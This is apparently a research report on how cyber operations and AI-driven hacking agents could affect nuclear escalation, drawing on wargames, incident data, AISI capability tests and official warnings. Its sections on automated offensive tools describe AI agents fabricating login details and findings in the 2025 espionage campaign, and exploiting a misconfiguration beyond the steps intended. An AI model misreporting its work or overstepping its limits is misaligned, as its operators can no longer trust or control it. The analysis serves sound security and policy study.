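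The nuclear-use figures rest on very few teams. The percentages correspond to roughly five of the 24 teams with only an exploit and three of the 26 with both. None of the 47 other teams used nuclear weapons. If the exploit had made no difference, and the eight teams that used nuclear weapons were a random selection from the 97 that played the second scenario, the chance that all eight would have had an exploit is about one in 270. That is decent evidence that the exploit mattered. But the gap between 21% and 11% is a difference of two teams and could easily be luck.

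### What confidence did

Teams with an exploit mostly used it against Other State's nuclear forces. When the researchers asked why, teams in both scenarios most often said they wanted to limit Other State's ability to launch. Many also considered the exploit less escalatory than other options, apparently because it was covert and would cause no visible explosion.

In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote explicitly about attacking Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty planned to use hacking alone, and 19 planned to combine it with other means, such as air strikes or special forces. The other four planned to attack without hacking, and none of them had an exploit. One team with an exploit wrote that it would use the cyberattack, then "use conventional attacks to destroy Other Country's nuclear weapons", then retake the lost territory. This is close to the cyber commitment problem that Gartzke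 and Lindsay described, in which a state is tempted to press ahead because its advantage is secret and perishable.

Schneider and colleagues' description of the players as overconfident is only partly fair, since the researchers had told teams with an exploit that it would probably work. Teams without an exploit are better evidence of overconfidence. Just over 30% of them included a cyberattack on Other State's nuclear command in their second-scenario plans, and many made it the centre of the plan, even though the researchers had told them in writing that they had no such access. Their belief in hacking must have predated the game.

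Being vulnerable themselves did little to stop teams from attacking. In the first scenario, teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability used the exploit about half as often as teams with only an exploit, which suggests some deterrence. By the second scenario that caution was gone, and some players said they felt pressure to use their exploit because they were vulnerable.

### What vulnerability did

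No team's plan linked a decision to use nuclear weapons to fear of being hacked. Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second thought it had made them more restrained about nuclear use. Some doubted that their weapons would work, and one player reported "doubts on [whether] our nuclear deterrence was real". Another team wanted to avoid nuclear war because its opponent could reach its command system and it could not reach the opponent's.

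But vulnerable teams looked for ways to ensure retaliation, and planned to delegate launch authority in advance or take people out of the decision altogether. One team wrote that it would emphasise "dead hand orders", which are orders to retaliate automatically if the leadership is gone. A team with both an exploit and a vulnerability went further in the first scenario, when the crisis was still fairly mild. It told lower-level commanders to launch in response to a nuclear attack *or* a successful attack on its nuclear command system, so a cyberattack that killed nobody would have been enough to start a nuclear war. The team planned to inform Other State of these orders.

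The study doesn't report how many teams chose predelegation, which was not one of the sixteen actions on the form. The researchers found it in the teams' written plans, so it is hard to say how common the impulse was, but the players thought of it without prompting. Schneider and colleagues worry that such orders invite mistakes. The vulnerable teams seemed to think predelegation made them safer, and against a deliberate attack they may have been right.

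The danger people fear most is a frightened government that fires first because hackers are in its system. On this evidence, that looks less likely than a confident government attacking because its own hackers are in another government's system. Schneider has since drawn the same lesson, saying in an interview for the Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026) that uncertainty confused players in her games and slowed them down, while cyber capabilities gave them confidence. Of the three routes to nuclear use, she considers deliberate escalation the most likely on the empirical evidence. She remarked that scholars love inadvertent escalation but find it very hard to prove.

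### How far the game can be trusted

The game does not refute Acton, though. He worries most about states that already doubt their ability to retaliate, and both countries in the game had large, varied nuclear forces, unlike North Korea. The vulnerable teams also learned about their weakness from an intelligence report. They never found foreign code in a warning centre, saw a launch order fail or had to work out whose hackers were responsible. Finding an intruder during a war may feel very different from reading that one could get in.

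Wargame players do not face annihilation, and nobody can be sure which way that biases the results. Real leaders may be more careful than players, but they may also be more frightened and exhausted. The researchers point to signs that players took the game seriously, and to the economist Thomas Schelling's recollection that participants in Cold War games began to treat them as something that could be real. Still, a session of about three hours can't reproduce the effects of a week without sleep.

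Group decisions may have made a nuclear strike less likely in the game than in reality. One player who pushed for a strike reported being "overruled and impeached", but an American president doesn't need the cabinet's agreement to order one.

The strongest reply to all these worries is that nuclear war is so terrible that leaders will avoid it whatever tools they have. Gartzke thinks hacking plays only a minor role in nuclear politics because its physical effects are so limited. The game gives this view some support. Teams faced an invasion and an enemy openly considering a nuclear strike, yet 91% of them did not use nuclear weapons. One team called firing first "a Rubicon we did not want to cross". Players also had a practical reason for caution, since an attacker whose exploit failed, or worked for an hour less than promised, would face whatever weapons survived.

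This reply is convincing about the final decision to launch but weaker about the steps before it. The same players who refused to fire nuclear weapons were quite willing to hack and bomb the rival's nuclear forces, and many believed that hacking was the gentle option. The fear of nuclear war did not restrain them there, perhaps because they did not think they were approaching it. The rival's reaction to failing communications and bombs falling on its missile bases matters next, but the game stopped before that point because nobody played the rival. The game's low rate of nuclear use therefore covers only the attacking side.

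### What past restraint can and cannot show

The incident data have the opposite problem. They record real governments under real pressure, but almost never during an intrusion into a nuclear command system in a crisis. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its chance per trial is probably below 3/*n*, with about 95% confidence. None of the 433 incidents in the dataset led to nuclear use, so the chance per incident is probably below 0.7%. That is a weak guarantee when states hack each other many times a year, and the incidents are not really independent. The rule gives no limit for intrusions into nuclear command systems during a crisis, because none has been publicly confirmed.

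The Institute for Defense Analyses cautions that researchers designed the work on rival states to find out whether cyber operations make a crisis or war more likely to break out. The effect of an operation once a crisis has begun is a separate question. Buchanan and Cunningham also question whether the existing findings would hold in a confrontation between the United States and China. If governments have mostly avoided each other's most dangerous systems, the rarity of escalation partly reflects their choice of targets and can't show what would happen if they targeted those systems.

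Much of the explanation for why cyber operations have rarely escalated also depends on hacking being slow. Borghard and Lonergan expect pauses because people need time to find new ways into systems, and the hackers Kostyuk and Zhukov studied could not keep up with the battlefield. Software that sped up this work would weaken that part of the argument. It would weaken the point about limited damage much less, because breaking into a power company faster doesn't make a blackout any deadlier.

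Schneider and colleagues ran the last session of their wargame in May 2020, before AI agents could carry out this kind of cyber operation. The exploit in the game was a single prepared weapon, and the teams decided whether and when to use it. No player was responsible for software already acting autonomously inside the other side's network.

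## What automated offensive tools can do

By late 2026, AI agents could carry out every stage of an ordinary data theft with only occasional human direction. Nearly all the public evidence comes from office networks and commercial software. Public tests have not included anything like the isolated, custom-built equipment in the older parts of a nuclear command system, so outsiders can only infer what these tools mean for nuclear forces.

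An intruder who wants to steal data surveys the target, finds a weakness, gets in, extends control to more machines and copies the files. A saboteur does much the same until the last step. Automated tools have handled single stages for decades, and QTFY's QScan platform combined two of those stages. AI agents can now also do the work between stages, interpreting results and deciding what to try next.

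### The campaign of September 2025

In September 2025 the American company Anthropic detected hackers using its Claude models for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group that the company believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic estimates that AI agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work against about 30 targets. The hackers got into only a small number of the targets, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Reveals it Detected and Stymied a Recent Cyber Breach*.

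The percentage is a share of the labour. People still chose the targets and approved the most serious steps, which the company put at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The model also sometimes made up login details that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. An intelligence agency trying to learn whether a rival was preparing to launch could hardly act on such reports unchecked.

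Anthropic later gave the campaign the top score on its risk scale, although the hackers had used only about as many techniques as medium-risk groups do. The company thought the campaign stood out because of how an AI agent had coordinated those techniques.

### How fast the ability is growing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tracks their hacking ability by *time horizon*. This is the length of the tasks a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long they take human experts. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, if the tasks resembled those in AISI's test suite. AISI capped how much text each model could process per task, and acknowledged that this understates what the best models can do.

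In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, which implies that the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year rather than almost threefold.

Two months later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* called it a step up in a field that was already improving quickly. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or a new rate of progress, partly because both models scored near the maximum on its tests. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos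 becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reported that a newer version of Mythos later completed every attack simulation AISI had at the time.

AISI responded by building harder simulations, which it calls ranges. The hardest so far, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The designers did not plant a route into it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models took control of the research part of the network in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

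The models received only a goal. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

These results have large caveats, many of which AISI raised itself. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop the models from hacking. The network ran automated protection, but no people or AI systems were watching it and responding. One important security feature was off for technical reasons, the network was small, and a set-up mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However, AISI noted that bigger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide might improve the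 results, and Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* also quotes his warning that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

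Some researchers expect a further stage of highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, which would plan and run complex attacks on well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. A simple projection from doubling times of about eight months suggested that these agents might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. Those dates are roughly three to eight doublings after November 2025. At 4.7 months per doubling, the same progress would take 15 to 36 months, which moves the range to between early 2027 and late 2028.

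The newest models have improved faster than the 4.7-month trend, so even the revised dates could be too late. The dates could also be too early, because time horizons are measured on tasks with a clear goal and no opponent. Operating for 15 hours on an unmonitored network is much less demanding than operating for a month on one that a military security team monitors.

### What attackers are doing with it

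The intrusions that defenders have seen are less inventive than those in AISI's laboratory. On 24 November 2026 the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the agency's judgement that AI had made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Attackers had mostly repurposed software that security professionals wrote to test their clients' defences, and ran it on cheap models. The agency believed that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw. The attacks were also noisy and so easy to detect, though the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier.

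According to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them*, the agency's annual review, published three weeks earlier, had also found that none of the AI use the agency observed in real attacks had enabled a new class of attack.

Limited access to the strongest models explains part of the gap between the laboratory and the field. Those models normally run on their makers' computers with safeguards, so many attackers use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without supervision. In mid-2026 AISI found that the best open-weight model trailed the frontier by four to seven months on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. If that lag holds, a freely downloadable model could match the Zero Energy result by about the middle of 2027. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA,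 had already stopped assuming a comfortable delay. It says in iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'* that researchers have used cheap open-weight models to reproduce many of the vulnerability discoveries made with Claude Mythos.

The NCSC can only describe intrusions that somebody noticed, so its sample overrepresents easily detected tools and would omit a state intelligence service that had built stealthier ones. Its statement is good evidence about criminals and careless state hackers, but much weaker evidence about the kind of team that would target a nuclear command system.

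American warnings describe the same trend. An FBI notice reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) concerns Artex, the tool the NCSC sees most often, which automates several phases of an intrusion. In some cases, attackers went from first targeting a victim to holding privileged access in under three hours. On 5 December the FBI warned of campaigns since at least October against several critical infrastructure sectors, including government and law enforcement. According to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), the bureau writes of "SI-enabled" attacks because an executive order tells agencies to say "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the term is not a claim about how capable the tools are.

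The FBI did not name the culprits, but Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* cites a New York Times report that officials increasingly suspect hackers affiliated with China of using Artex in several recent breaches. The breached systems included an unclassified one that the CIA uses to analyse public information and an FBI database of warrants and background checks. American agencies have not confirmed the allegation, and China rejects it.

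If officials are right, a state's hackers used a public tool that criminals also use. That would make attribution harder, because investigators have often identified a group partly by the distinctive software it wrote. Acton worries about officials facing one nuclear rival who find code left by another. A shared tool would give them even less evidence of who left it.

### What carries over to nuclear systems

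The evidence applies most directly to the networks around nuclear command. The weapons complex's office computers run commercial products, and intruders got in through two of them, SharePoint and SolarWinds. Nuclear forces also depend on telephone and power companies, which often run old equipment connected to the outside world. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes the NCSC's assessment that by 2028 attackers are "highly likely" to use AI against known vulnerabilities in such equipment. The evidence will also apply to more of the American command system as engineers move it from dedicated wires to internet protocols.

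It applies much less well to the old core of that system. In Zero Energy the models began with a connection to the target network. To reach a machine with no outside connection, a hacker first needs a person or a device to cross the gap. Stuxnet reportedly entered the Natanz plant on a portable drive. That case shows that isolation can fail, but also that crossing the gap takes spies and luck, which an AI model does not supply.

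Secrecy is a second obstacle. Models' training data covers commercial products well because their manuals, code and discussions of their faults are widely available online. Nobody has published the manual for a decades-old message processor in a missile launch centre. The Zero Energy runs suggest that this obstacle is smaller than it used to be, since the models worked out unfamiliar behaviour by experiment. But they could fail for 15 hours without consequence, whereas an intruder experimenting on a live nuclear network risks breaking something or alerting its operators with every failed attempt.

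Hackers normally practise on a copy of the target system. The builders of Stuxnet reportedly had centrifuges of the same type as Iran's. Attackers usually have no copy of a rival's launch system, and AI doesn't provide one. But AI does make stolen material more useful, because a model can search stolen code for flaws without the owner's knowledge. Thefts from defence contractors, like those that American officials attribute to QTFY, may therefore matter more for nuclear security than they did when scarce experts needed months to analyse what was stolen.

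Isolating a network also doesn't protect signals that travel through the air. An enemy can receive some of the radio and satellite transmissions that carry nuclear orders without entering any network, so their secrecy depends on encryption. On 2 December 2026 the NSA warned that discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that the agency told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to stronger standards. In a joint statement with two other agencies, it also said that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that the NSA wants operators to isolate and monitor any system they can't fix immediately. Nobody has said publicly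 which weakness the companies found or whether it affects the codes that protect nuclear orders.

In The Conversation in May 2026, the researcher Thomas Fraise argued more generally that no one can certify the absence of flaws in a nuclear system. A search that finds no flaws may have missed some. The Zero Energy network illustrates this. If its owners had tested it only with GPT-5.6 Sol, every attack would have failed, and they might reasonably have called the network secure. Newer models then broke into it every time.

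Fraise's point is correct, and it undercuts any official promise that a command system is invulnerable. It shows less about the actual danger, because a flaw does no harm if no intruder can reach it. Hyten's remark that the old system faced minimal cyber threats was more about how hard the system was to reach than about whether it had flaws. But what Acton fears could happen without a usable flaw, as long as a government doubts its own system, and each new model that breaks into something its predecessor could not gives that government another reason to doubt.

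### Speed, intensity and control

The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argued in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that cyber operations usually disappoint the governments that order them, because improving an operation's speed, intensity or control tends to worsen the other two. Hackers have to stay hidden while they turn someone else's system against its owner. Speed is difficult because learning an unfamiliar system takes time. Intensity, meaning a large effect, usually requires reaching better-protected machines. Control, meaning the intended effect and no others, requires knowing the system better than a hidden outsider normally can.

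Maschmeyer tested the idea on Russian operations against Ukraine. The 2015 attack on the power grid took well over a year to prepare and caused a blackout that lasted only hours. NotPetya did far more damage, but its makers lost control of it and it spread as far as Russian companies. The 2016 attack on Kyiv's electricity supply is the most relevant here because the hackers automated more of the work than in 2015, but the blackout lasted only about an hour.

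Bahrami and colleagues argued in March 2026 that AI relaxes this trade-off. The evidence since then supports them on speed. Models that cost a few hundred dollars per run now do in a day or two what AISI's older models could not do, and attackers have gained privileged access to real victims' systems within hours. But the attackers in Maschmeyer's cases spent some of their time learning how a particular power company worked, and the Zero Energy models never had to understand what the fictional company did. Someone who wanted to delay a launch order would have to understand the procedures of the people who send it.

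AI lets one team work on thirty targets at once, which could considerably raise the total damage in a country. There is less evidence that it makes individual attacks more intense, since the NCSC has seen no new class of attack. Silencing a nuclear command system depends on reaching a few very well-protected places, so being able to work on many targets at once helps less there.

The claim is weakest on whether operators can control these tools. In Zero Energy, AISI had accidentally misconfigured a router, and the models used the fault to reach protected machines without first completing the steps AISI had intended. This was harmless in a simulation, and any good hacker would have done the same. But an agent given a goal with no stated limits may take whatever path works, and on a real military network that path might run through a system that also carries nuclear warnings. Success at the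 test's narrow goal doesn't show whether an agent would cause side effects. The fabricated reports in the 2025 campaign are also evidence of weak control, because operators who can't trust an agent's account of what it did don't fully control it.

A careful operator could use the time AI saves to gather better intelligence and run more checks, which would also give it some more control. AI therefore probably lets hackers do better on every goal with the same resources, but they must still choose which goals to favor. A government that wants the fastest possible operation will still give up control to get it, and governments are most likely to want that in a crisis.

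### Attackers and defenders

Defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws that attackers could otherwise exploit, so better AI does not automatically favour the attacker. Britain has started a project that uses advanced AI to look for vulnerabilities in government code, and its pilot uncovered hundreds of potential problems, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

Finding flaws is now faster than fixing them, because people still have to check each one, write a repair and install it without breaking anything. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, expects a "patch wave", a rush of software updates as AI exposes years of neglected problems. Until it passes, any organisation that is slow to update will have known weaknesses that attackers can work through at machine speed.

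David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the reason is mostly organisational. An attacker loses little if an agent crashes a machine, but a defender who makes the same mistake may shut down a hospital or a bank, so companies hesitate to let software act on live systems by itself. Chismon advises them to start with the least risky tasks, often those where the AI only advises a person, and wants research into how to prove that an action is low-risk before anyone automates it.

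That argument applies especially to nuclear command. Few officials would allow an agent to disconnect part of a missile-warning network on its own, because a false alarm by the defensive software would cause the kind of outage an attacker wants. Haigh urges organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, but the American military certifies equipment before trusting it with nuclear orders, which seems hard to do within hours.

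The defenders of such a system also have advantages that a bank lacks. They can disconnect it from nearly everything, which is close to what the NCSC now recommends for any old system that its owners cannot scan, patch or monitor effectively. Before a new component enters service, they can use the best available models to attack a copy of it for months, with no risk of discovery and with the full design, which an attacker would have to steal. Lin recommends running the old and new American systems side by side for a period, which would be a good time for this testing because engineers could fix what the models found while the country still had a working system.

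## How automation shortens the time for decisions

Decision time is the time leaders have between learning of a threat and having to respond. Writers on nuclear weapons often warn that AI is shortening it, but a crisis that involves hacking has several processes running at once, each with its own timing. A missile takes a fixed time to arrive, and leaders have only part of that time to decide. Hackers need time after breaking into a system to cause an effect, and investigators need time to work out what an intruder was doing and who sent it.

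Automation can greatly shorten the time hackers need and delay investigators by giving them more intrusions than they can handle, but it does not change a missile's flight time. How much it affects the time a leader has to decide depends on whether missiles are already in the air.

### After a launch

A Russian land-based missile takes 25 to 30 minutes to reach the United States. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) describes how American officials would spend that time if the president wanted to fire back before the warheads landed. Bruce Blair was a missile launch officer before becoming a researcher and a campaigner against nuclear weapons.

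| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the missile's engine |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officials alert the president and call advisers |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles and confirm the attack |
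| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 20 | The president gives an order, and the Pentagon checks his identity and sends it out |
| 20 to 27 | Crews verify the order and launch missiles from their silos |
| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |
| 35 to 40 | American submarines begin to fire |

On this timetable the president has about seven minutes to think. A similar timeline from the Nuclear Threat Initiative leaves two or three minutes at best, because officials need so much of the half-hour to confirm that the attack is real.

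The launch procedure was designed for speed. In *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, Knight-Boyle (2025) quotes former CIA director Michael Hayden: "It's not designed to debate the decision." About a dozen senior advisers could join the call, but Blair wrote that some had failed to get on the line in time, both in real events and in exercises. Those who join only listen unless the president asks for their views. Blair also knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly sent a practice launch order as a real one.

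Hackers can reduce the president's time to decide by causing delays before the president joins the call. Johnson and Krabill (2020) write in *AI, Cyberspace, and Nuclear Weapons* that NORAD officers have under three minutes to assess the first signs of an attack. Officers who suspected tampering with their sensors would want longer. If the extra checks took four minutes, the president would have three minutes left by Blair's estimate and none by the Nuclear Threat Initiative's. An intruder could also do harm just by delaying the radar reports. Knight-Boyle warns that a president under this much pressure might order a launch based on the satellite warning alone, before the radars reported.

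Even without AI, a faulty circuit or simple malware could make the officers lose the same four minutes. Automation makes the problem more likely only if it puts more intruders near the warning system or gives officers more reason to suspect that one is there.

### Before a launch

Technicians will probably find most intruders when no missile is in the air. In those cases, the half-hour limit set by a missile's flight time doesn't apply, and how long leaders have to decide depends on what they are afraid of losing.

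*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden et al., 2019), a study ordered by Congress, separates decisions that a president must make in minutes from those that allow hours or a few days. It describes three situations in which the United States might benefit from using nuclear weapons quickly: when it wants to restore deterrence after an opponent's nuclear strike, destroy an opponent's weapons before they are fired, or use its own forces before losing them or control of them.

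A hacker can bring about only the last of these. The deadline is then the victim's own guess about when the intruder could act. Officials who think an intruder needs another six months to disable their launch communications have six months to investigate, complain and repair. That time shrinks to an afternoon if they come to think the intruder could do it that quickly, even though nothing else about the two countries' forces has changed.

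Governments have good reason to revise their beliefs about how much time attackers need. The 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid took more than a year to prepare, whereas attackers with automated tools now sometimes gain privileged access to fairly ordinary computers within hours. Nobody has shown that software could learn to stop a launch order that quickly, but a frightened government may not distinguish between breaking into an ordinary computer and disabling a nuclear command system.

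In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Georgetown University researcher Lohn (2025) considers how AI might change dozens of common claims about cyber conflict, and calls the answers preliminary. Scanning a network or downloading a file is already so fast that AI cannot speed it up much, and an attacker may have to work slowly anyway to avoid detection. AI can mainly shorten slow technical jobs, such as finding a flaw or figuring out how an unfamiliar program works.

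Lohn infers from this that if a campaign takes days, attackers have less need to hide destructive code in a rival's networks years ahead, because they can wait until they want the effect. There would then be fewer implants for somebody to find and misread in peacetime. But an attacker who waits will usually break in during a crisis, when the victim is most afraid and has the least time to find out what is going on. On balance this seems worse for stability, since a government that finds an implant in a quiet year usually responds with a diplomatic protest. Implants will not disappear either, because Lohn expects states to keep spying on each other's networks for as long as the intelligence is useful.

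### The investigators' backlog

Even before AI agents existed, attributing a cyberattack took longer than most crises last. According to Lohn, it can take months or years. The US government needed four months in the SolarWinds case. Johnson and Krabill thought it would be almost impossible to detect and confirm an AI-assisted attack on a nuclear system, let alone attribute it, in the time available before a launch.

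Automation can make this worse simply by increasing the number of incidents to investigate. Suppose a military has ten teams of investigators working round the clock, and each team needs 48 hours per incident. Together they finish five incidents a day, so they can keep up with the four that normally arrive.

Now suppose a crisis begins and 20 incidents arrive each day. The backlog grows by 15 a day, so after three days 45 incidents are waiting. If the intrusions then stopped entirely, the teams would need nine days to clear the backlog. If arrivals fell back to four a day, the backlog would shrink by only one incident a day and take 45 days to clear. These numbers are invented, but any team that receives work faster than it can finish it will fall behind in the same way, and the backlog can last much longer than the burst that caused it.

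Teams can reorder the queue by taking a quick look at each new incident. At two hours each, the 20 incidents that arrive daily would take 40 of the 240 team-hours available, and full investigations would fall from five a day to about four. This small reduction would let teams pick out the one or two incidents closest to nuclear forces. But a quick look is least reliable where conventional and nuclear missions share equipment, because investigators may need the full 48 hours to learn that a supply server also feeds a warning centre. Even the first incident in the queue still takes two days to investigate.

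AI can also shorten the queue. If software cut the work on each incident from 48 hours to 12, the same ten teams could handle 20 a day and no backlog would form. Lohn thinks AI could help investigators compare evidence from many more sources. Even if software carried out an entire intrusion, investigators would still have many clues, such as the attacker's motive, the ownership of the servers and the private communications of foreign leaders. The code itself would be weaker evidence of who attacked if rival states used the same tools.

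Lohn also suggests that a captured AI agent might reveal its purpose in a way that an ordinary implant cannot. Investigators could run the agent in a sealed test environment, question it, and see whether it ever tries to do damage, which could save days of code analysis. Finding no such attempt would reassure them only if the agent's owners could not easily replace it with a more aggressive version, and Lohn advises defenders to assume that they could do so easily.

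The size of the backlog therefore depends on how fast software creates incidents and how fast other software sorts them. Defenders are at a disadvantage because some of the best evidence comes from spies and intercepted conversations, and AI does little to speed up its collection. Until an investigation finishes, officials have to rely on what they already suspected, as they did in the Solar Sunrise case.

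### When both sides automate

Defenders often need permission before they act, such as when they want to stop a suspicious program or wipe an infected machine. Lohn notes that an organisation can respond faster by delegating that authority in advance. Lohn also argues that governments may delegate more decisions to AI than its quality justifies, because each fears that a rival will gain an advantage by doing so first.

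A hypothetical case shows how this could go wrong between two nuclear-armed states, A and B, during a military confrontation:

1. An AI agent working for A enters one of B's military supply networks to find out where B is sending troops.
2. B's defensive software notices odd behaviour and cuts off that part of the network within seconds. The same equipment carries data from a warning radar, so B's warning centre loses the radar too.
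3. B's software also disables the foreign servers that control the intruder. A's military happens to use those servers for other things.
4. A's software registers a cyberattack on military communications. It closes A's own connections and disrupts the systems in B from which the attack came.
5. B's warning officers now have a missing radar, an intruder in a military network and a fresh attack from A. Officers in A have an attack on their communications, which appears to have come out of nowhere.

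At this point each side's officers could reasonably think the other was preparing for a strike, although A only wanted information about troop movements and B only wanted to remove an intruder. The whole exchange might take a few minutes, and each side would appear as the aggressor in the other's records.

Nobody has publicly documented a loop like this between two states, so it remains an inference from things that happen separately. Governments enter rivals' networks to disrupt attacks in progress, and nuclear and conventional forces share equipment. The most speculative step is that both governments would let software strike back abroad without human approval. If either government requires that approval, the loop stops at that step.

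Waiting for a person's approval does the least harm when the software is about to disable a server in another country. B has a good reason to cut off an infected network in seconds, since the intruder may spread, but it has much less reason to disable a foreign server that quickly, particularly when it doesn't yet know whose server it is. Human approval would also be useful before the software cuts any link that carries warning data. A person who knew what the supply network carried could have told the software to watch the intruder for ten more minutes.

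People can still stop the escalation at later decisions. B's warning officers would normally telephone the radar site, where staff could tell them that the radar was working and only the link had failed. Someone would then have to decide whether to put nuclear forces on alert. But by this stage software has already made the situation worse, and the people who come in have to explain it under pressure. Johnson and Krabill point to the gap between the moment an automated system goes wrong and the moment its operator can correct it, and they expect the gap to be shorter when an enemy has caused the failure on purpose. A person who has thirty seconds and sees only the software's recommendation will probably approve it, regardless of the rules on human control.

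### Fast hackers, slow governments

Many specialists would reply that cyber conflict is fast at the tactical level but slow at the strategic level, because political decisions take longer than computer operations. The long record of indictments and sanctions mostly supports this view. Two automated systems could reach a stalemate in an afternoon, before the governments involved had arranged a meeting.

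Lohn expects strategic decisions to stay slow as long as people want to stay in control. These decisions take time because the people involved want different things and often have not said what they want. A more intelligent machine would still have to find that out. The pace depends much more on how brazen a government is and how much it is willing to delegate than on how fast its tools run.

This argument is convincing for ordinary intrusions but less convincing for the case of A and B, because no minister or general there made a strategic decision until the end. Software and junior officers made a series of tactical decisions that together produced a failed radar link and what looked like an attack. Slow deliberation would help the leaders at that point, provided they believed they had time for it.

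Waiting is less risky for leaders whose nuclear forces could survive an attack and retaliate. Chambers and colleagues observe that a president can always hold fire and keep gathering information. They describe the American nuclear posture as highly survivable and think it unlikely that a president would come under pressure to use the forces before losing them. In Blair's timetable, American submarines begin firing only after the first Russian warheads have landed, so the president has to decide within seven minutes only to save the missiles in silos. Knight-Boyle notes that the president can let the warheads land before deciding what to do.

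Submarines depend on others for the order to fire, and a cyberattack could keep that order from reaching them. Chambers and colleagues write that the fear of losing contact with the force is a source of time pressure in a large-scale attack. For that reason, they advise the government to make its command and communications systems more survivable, along with the weapons themselves. They also recommend keeping the ability to launch quickly. Giving it up would reduce the danger of a hasty mistake, but in their view it would weaken deterrence and could leave a president without an option in an extreme case. The critics whose concerns led Congress to order the study feared that this ability could let a president launch on a false warning.

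The advice to wait is less useful to North Korea or Pakistan, which have more reason to doubt that their weapons would survive an attack and so more reason to delegate launch authority to lower-ranking officers. Automation therefore shortens decision time most for governments that already felt they had too little. Those governments may also have the fewest investigators, so a backlog of investigations would form sooner.

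### AI advice to a leader under attack

A country under attack can also use automation, some of which would give its leaders more time to decide. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, describes several ways AI might help American warning officers. Software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles. It could also detect unusual readings from a failing sensor, which would be useful because technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile.

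If tools like these work, officers could dismiss a false alarm in the first minutes, and in a real attack the president would join the call with better information and more time. Chambers and colleagues similarly suggested clearer ways to present information to a president in a crisis and better ways to detect the signs that come before an attack.

Agahi mainly worries that a program can correctly detect a launch but misjudge what it means. A missile test and the first shot of a war may produce similar sensor readings, and the software may lack the political knowledge needed to tell them apart. Agahi cites the 2026 war in which the United States and Israel fought Iran. The American military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets, which greatly reduced the time that targeting took. On 28 February a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people,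 at least 123 of them children. Agahi presents the strike as a warning about acting on intelligence that nobody has properly checked.

American nuclear operations do not yet seem to use AI much. In June 2026 the defence analysts Scharre and Depp judged that the Pentagon was giving this use of AI less priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. They noted some progress in using AI to protect the nuclear command system against hackers. But interest is growing, and Agahi reports that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and look for connections that human analysts might miss.

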